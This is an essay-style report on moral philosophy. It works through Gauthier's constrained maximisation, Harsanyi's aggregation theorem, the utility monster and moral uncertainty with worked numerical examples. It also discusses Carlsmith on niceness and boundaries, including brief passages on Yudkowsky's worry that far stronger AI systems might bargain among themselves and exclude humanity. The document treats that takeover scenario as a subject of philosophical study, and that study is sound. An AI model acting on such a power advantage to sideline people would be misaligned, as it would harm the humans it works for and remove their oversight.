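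A constrained maximiser gets an average of 1 + p from her own kind and 1 − q from the others, so overall she can expect

r(1 + p) + (1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximiser gets 3 with probability q when he meets a constrained one, and 1 otherwise, so he can expect

1 + 2rq.

The first figure is larger exactly when rp > (1 + r)q, which is the same as

p/q > 1 + 1/r.

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than the others only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled. If only a tenth is constrained, they must be more than eleven times as likely. For example, suppose half are constrained and they recognise each other 60% of the time. If they are fooled 10% of the time, their average payoff is 1.25 and the others' is 1.10. If they are fooled 30% of the time, their average falls to 1.15 and the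 others' rises to 1.30. So the argument works among people who are hard to deceive, but it gives a skilled liar no reason to become a constrained maximiser.

The result also depends on r, the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. The first constrained maximiser has nobody to cooperate with. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) refines the model to allow for accidental exploitation, but argues that it applies only to a single person entering a population of people who merely follow rules. If everyone is deciding what kind of agent to be, r depends on what they all decide, and nobody can treat it as given.

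Even if people benefit from having the disposition, it may not be rational to act on it. Suppose Tom has already kept quiet and Marta is wondering whether to play. Gauthier thought that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit imagined a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, so that threats won't work on him. His actions under the drug's influence are irrational, even though it was rational for him to take it.

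Kuhn (2016), in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that authorities on game theory have disputed whether the dilemma is a suitable tool for thinking about morality. One of them, the economist Ken Binmore, argued that the payoffs must already include everything that motivates the players. If Marta stays quiet when she could have had 3, 3 was the wrong number, perhaps because she cares about keeping her word.

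According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier later stopped describing the parties as maximisers, and in 2013 described them instead as rational cooperators who don't want to leave any benefits of cooperation unclaimed. They work out what share of their greatest possible gain each person would get under each arrangement, and choose the one that makes the smallest share as large as possible. If Marta could gain at most 10 and Tom at most 4, an arrangement that gives Marta 5 and Tom 2 gives each of them half of their greatest possible gain. This account is attractive, but it relies on a new conception of rational action, which a straightforward maximiser can reject.

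### People with nothing to offer

Suppose Tom is bedridden and has no trumpet, and nobody in the building would take his side. He can't help or harm Marta. On Gauthier's account, she then seems to have no reason to consider him, although he needs his sleep more than before.

Gauthier added a condition, taken from John Locke, that nobody may start bargaining with advantages gained by making others worse off. That would prevent Marta from locking Tom up and then offering him his freedom for his savings. But it doesn't remove natural differences in strength and talent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the exclusion of the powerless a serious problem for the theory.

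Lawrence Becker replied that many disabled people already contribute to society, or could if others made suitable adjustments, so everyone gains by including them. For those who can't contribute, he proposed an insurance scheme that healthy people would also have reason to join. But someone who knows she is healthy has little reason to pay the same premium as someone who is already ill. She might agree if she didn't know her own condition, but Gauthier's bargainers know who they are.

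Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers emphasised trust instead. Cooperation takes less effort when people don't have to police each other, and someone who depends on carers can help create a climate of trust by deciding not to expect betrayal. This makes dependent people participants as well as recipients. But their contribution gives a powerful person a reason to look after them only if she needs their trust and couldn't get the same benefit more easily some other way.

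The powerful might also protect the weak because they love them. In Andrew Cohen's example, Bob will make a contract with Jane only if she accepts that his dog, Rosko, has moral standing of his own. If Jane then harms Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. A stray dog has no one like Bob to insist on its standing. Julia Tanner worries that moral standing gained this way depends on whom the contractors happen to care about, and that they may protect only some kinds of animal, and only when it is convenient.

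The same problem could arise for humanity as a whole. In an essay on who can be trusted with the future, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that Yudkowsky expects advanced AI systems to be so much stronger than people that we will have almost nothing to trade and no way to defend ourselves. The AI systems might bargain with each other and leave us out.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Someone who ranks outcomes impartially has no reason to ask who owns a trumpet. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that such a ranking must take a particular form if it meets three conditions:

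1. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The impartial ranking satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the ranking treats them as equally good.

It follows that the ranking orders options by a weighted sum of people's utilities,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is its weight.

The utilities must be added, because only a weighted sum passes every test of the following kind. Suppose practising at nine has a utility of 4 for Marta and 0 for Tom, and waiting until two has a utility of 0 for her and 7 for him. Tossing a coin between the two gives them expected utilities of 2 and 3.5. Suppose also that a shorter practice session would give them exactly 2 and 3.5 for certain. Neither of them prefers the short session to the coin toss or the reverse, so the impartial ranking must place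 the two level. The short session must therefore score halfway between practising at nine and waiting until two. Multiplying their utilities would fail this test, because it would give those two options a score of 0 and the short session a score of 7.

The conditions so far allow Tom's weight to be zero or even negative. A stronger version of the third condition prevents this by adding that if nobody prefers B to A and at least one person prefers A, the ranking must put A first. Suppose Tom wants the hall light off at night and nobody else minds either way. If his weight were zero, the ranking would treat on and off as equally good, which the stronger condition forbids. (If Tom's preferences always matched Anna's, a ranking could give him no weight of his own, but it would still take account of what he wants through hers.) A condition that applied only when *everyone* prefers A would allow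 zero weights, since even a ranking that copied Marta's preferences and ignored everyone else's would meet it.

A positive weight may still be tiny. For example, weights of a million for Marta and 1 for Tom would satisfy the stronger condition. Equal weights require the further assumption that it makes no difference who occupies which position. They also require a common scale for Marta's and Tom's utilities, which the axioms don't provide.

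Marta can reject all this by saying that she is deciding what she wants, not ranking outcomes for the whole building. If she has no preference about the hall light, no axiom obliges her to break the tie in Tom's favour. But suppose she agrees to do so whenever her own interests leave a tie. Using Tom's wishes only to break ties would give her own interests lexical priority, which violates continuity. If her overall preferences are to satisfy continuity, she has to give his wishes some positive weight, and so accept some small enough risk to her practice for the sake of his sleep. A paperclip maximiser can avoid this conclusion because it need not agree to break ties in anyone else's favour.

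Even someone trying to be impartial may reject the second condition. If Tom and Anna are equally ill and there is only one dose of medicine, giving it to Tom and tossing a coin for it score the same in a weighted sum with equal weights. The economist Peter Diamond thought tossing the coin was better, because it gives both a chance.

Harsanyi believed that his theorem supported utilitarianism. Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose among gambles and need not measure how well off people are. Suppose everyone is cautious about gambling with their well-being, so that a person with well-being w has utility √w. One outcome gives Tom 16 units of well-being and Marta none, and another gives Tom 4 and Marta 9. A utilitarian who adds up well-being favours the first outcome, by 16 to 13, but Harsanyi's ranking with equal weights favours the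 second, because the utilities add up to 4 in the first and 5 in the second.

John Broome has suggested that we may have no better measure of how much good something does a person than the weight it should get in choices under risk. If so, utility does measure well-being. The two sides disagree about what the ranking adds up, but neither position justifies giving Tom a weight of zero.

### The utility monster

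Even when a ranking counts everyone, the top-ranked outcome can be one where a single individual gets everything. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose the monster and nine ordinary people have 109 units of food to share. Each unit gives the monster 100 units of utility and anyone else 1, however much food they already have. Total utility is highest when the monster gets all the food, which is a corner solution.

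Diminishing returns help a little. If the monster's utility is 100 ln x and each of the others has a utility of ln y, the best division gives the monster 100 units for every 1 that each of the others gets. Adding up the square roots of well-being, with the original figures of 100 and 1 per unit, gives the same division.

Parfit doubted that we can imagine a being whose life goes millions of times better than ours. If he is right, our horror at the monster may not be a reliable guide. Nozick's example still matters here because the nine people can't complain that anyone overlooked them, since their utility had the same weight as the monster's. If they have a complaint, it is that one may not take certain things from a person, however much that would raise the total. That is a demand for side constraints rather than a fairer sum.

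### Being unsure whether others matter

Marta may believe that Tom's sleep gives her no reason to wait, but she is unlikely to be certain of it. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), defend a way of acting on such doubts, at least where the rival views can be compared. They call it maximising expected choiceworthiness, and it treats moral views much as expected utility theory treats states of the world. If p₁ is her confidence in the first view and C₁(A) is how much reason there is to do A according to that view, then

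EC(A) = p₁C₁(A) + p₂C₂(A) + …

Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that only her own projects give her reasons and 10 per cent confident that Tom's rest does too:

| | Only her projects count (90%) | Tom's rest counts too (10%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practise at nine | 4 | −10 | 2.6 |
| Wait until two | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

She should practise. But at 80 and 20 per cent, practising scores 1.2 and waiting still scores 2, so she should wait, even though she still thinks Tom probably doesn't count. The answer changes when her confidence in the second view reaches one in seven. A view on which nothing matters doesn't affect the comparison, because it gives every option the same score.

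Disagreement might lower her confidence. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither should stay as confident as before. Sidgwick thought the same about moral intuitions. If his intuition conflicted with another person's, and he had no more reason to suspect that person of error than himself, he said the conflict should reduce him to "a state of neutrality", at least for a time.

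Thomas Kelly objects that it matters who reasoned well. If my arithmetic was right, the evidence favoured my answer all along, and I shouldn't necessarily meet you halfway. Reliability is also harder to judge in ethics, because there is no bill to check answers against. Marta can still ask whether Anna has thought about the matter carefully and whether Anna stands to gain from her answer. Marta gains from believing that Tom doesn't count, so she has reason to trust her own judgement a little less. She also shouldn't give ten friends who all learned their morals from the same teacher ten times the weight of one.

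All of this applies only if Marta makes a claim that could be mistaken. If she says only that she wants to play at nine, Anna's disagreement isn't evidence against her, just as a dislike of Bach wouldn't be. But if she says that music matters more than a nurse's sleep, she is claiming something that thoughtful people deny.

The method requires comparing amounts of value across different views, and it isn't clear how to do that. Suppose we divide every number in the second column by ten. The second view still ranks the options in the same order and by the same proportions, and neither view gives us a reason to prefer the old numbers or the new ones. But the second view now gives practising −1 and waiting 0.2. At 80 and 20 per cent, practising then scores 3.0 and waiting about 1.6, so Marta should practise after all.

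One solution is to rescale the views so that their scores vary equally across the available options. With only two options, each view then gives 1 to the better option and −1 to the other, so the more probable view always wins, however terrible the mistake would be according to the less probable one. Another solution, associated with Bostrom and Ord, is to imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain with each other. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose avoiding the comparison by acting on the view one finds most credible. The answer can then depend on how one counts views. If Marta divides her self-centred view into two versions with 30 per cent each, a rival view with 40 per cent becomes the most credible.

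Without some such limit, a very improbable moral view can also dominate a decision if it implies that enormous amounts of value are at stake, which is the same problem of fanaticism that arises with gambles.

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman reject the project. They think that what a person should do depends on what matters, not on her beliefs about it, so Marta's doubts can't make it wrong for her to practise if Tom in fact gives her no reason to stop, or excuse her if he does. Even if they are wrong, the argument from uncertainty can influence only an agent that is trying to act on good reasons, and a paperclip maximiser is not trying to do that.

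### Niceness without shared goals

An agent can have a good goal for what to fill the universe with and still not care about other agents. In another essay, Carlsmith points out that a classical utilitarian with enough power would, in theory, also destroy everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient use of matter compared with whatever would produce the most pleasure. Its goal is better than making paperclips, but the people it would kill for their atoms could object to it for much the same reason.

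He argues that the missing element is niceness, which means giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. If aliens don't want to be killed, that in itself is a reason not to kill them. Similarly, Marta may see no point in Tom's plan to visit every football ground in England. If she is nice, she still has a reason to lend him her road atlas, because he wants to go and lending it is little trouble.

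Carlsmith also emphasises boundaries. He imagines a sect of friendly, law-abiding people whose main hobby is filling their garages and gardens with paperclips. In a liberal society, this is their own business, like collecting stamps or getting drunk in front of bad television, and an outsider's preference about what they do with their gardens is a meddling one. He thinks a traveller who found a peaceful civilisation that felt no suffering and spent everything on paperclips should probably leave it mostly alone, even though the traveller would much rather see joy than paperclips.

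In this report's terms, niceness combines promoting with honouring. Lending the atlas helps promote what Tom values, while leaving the paperclip gardens alone honours their owners' right to run their own lives. Carlsmith doesn't think all preferences deserve this treatment. He rejects the view that we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because some people are sadists. Boundaries also don't rule out interfering with a parent who tortures a child behind closed curtains.

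He acknowledges that much remains unsettled, including when something becomes somebody's property and whether a government may tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor people who prefer staples. He also supposes that the sect gradually and honestly becomes rich enough to turn most of the universe into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a large, safe garden. Nobody has crossed a boundary, but he thinks the outcome would be a catastrophic waste. So respect for boundaries isn't enough for a good future, and somebody who cares about love and joy must also have the means to bring them about.

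A utilitarian can use this admission against Carlsmith by asking why the paperclip-lovers' property rights should be allowed to cause waste if it is catastrophic. Carlsmith answers that competing for unclaimed resources is permissible, but attacking people for using theirs badly is not. That distinction is familiar and seems right between human neighbours, but it becomes harder to defend as the amount at stake grows. It also gives an agent that isn't already nice no reason to accept it. Yudkowsky regards niceness as a contingent product of human history, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that every intelligent agent would come to share it.

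### When each agent fears the other's ideal

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out just one part could make an optimised future worthless. If boredom no longer counted, for instance, the future might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever. Carlsmith observes that this argument, if it works, applies to people as well as machines, since some of his own friends would accept such a future. Classical utilitarians and those who care only about reducing suffering agree about most ordinary choices, but with unlimited power the utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the others would empty it. If small differences in values are enough to make an optimised future worthless, most people are paperclip maximisers from each other's point of view. Someone who fully accepted this could not trust anyone else, or even her future self if a book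 changed her mind.

Carlsmith presents this as a reason to question the assumptions and to worry about unchecked power, not as a reason to seize control first. A small model shows why both sides have something to fear. Two agents, A and B, have 10 units to divide. They share one value, s, and each has another that the other doesn't care about, a or b. Their utilities are

U(A) = s × a and U(B) = s × b.

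If A controls everything, she gives 5 units to s and 5 to a. She then scores 25 and B scores 0, even though they agree about half of the spending. If B controls everything, the scores are reversed. If they compromise on 5 units for s and 2.5 each for a and b, both score 12.5.

Suppose that fighting would destroy one unit and leave the winner with the other nine, worth 20.25 to them. With an even chance of winning, each expects about 10.1 from a fight and does better to compromise. But if A has more than about a 62 per cent chance of winning, she does better to fight. So the weaker agent is safe only while the stronger one can't be too confident of winning, as with Gauthier's bargainers.

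A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected to the related inference that it must be bad for us to add more agents who don't share our values. Ordinary population growth adds such agents, and the reader doubted that a person would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. Other people trade, invent things and keep each other company. The reader allowed that newcomers could be bad for us if they were warlike or allied against us. Having many agents with different values isn't automatically safe either. Carlsmith notes that a world shared by a staple maximiser and a drawing-pin maximiser might have no more room for people than one run by a single machine.

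Would it help B if A were nice? Suppose A adds half of B's utility to her own, so that she maximises

s × a + ½(s × b) = s × (a + ½b).

A now cares, for its own sake, about what B values, but she still gives it nothing, because a unit spent on *a* always adds twice as much as a unit spent on *b*. If *a* and *b* had diminishing returns, she might give B something. Otherwise, B needs a share that A will leave alone even when she could get more from it herself.
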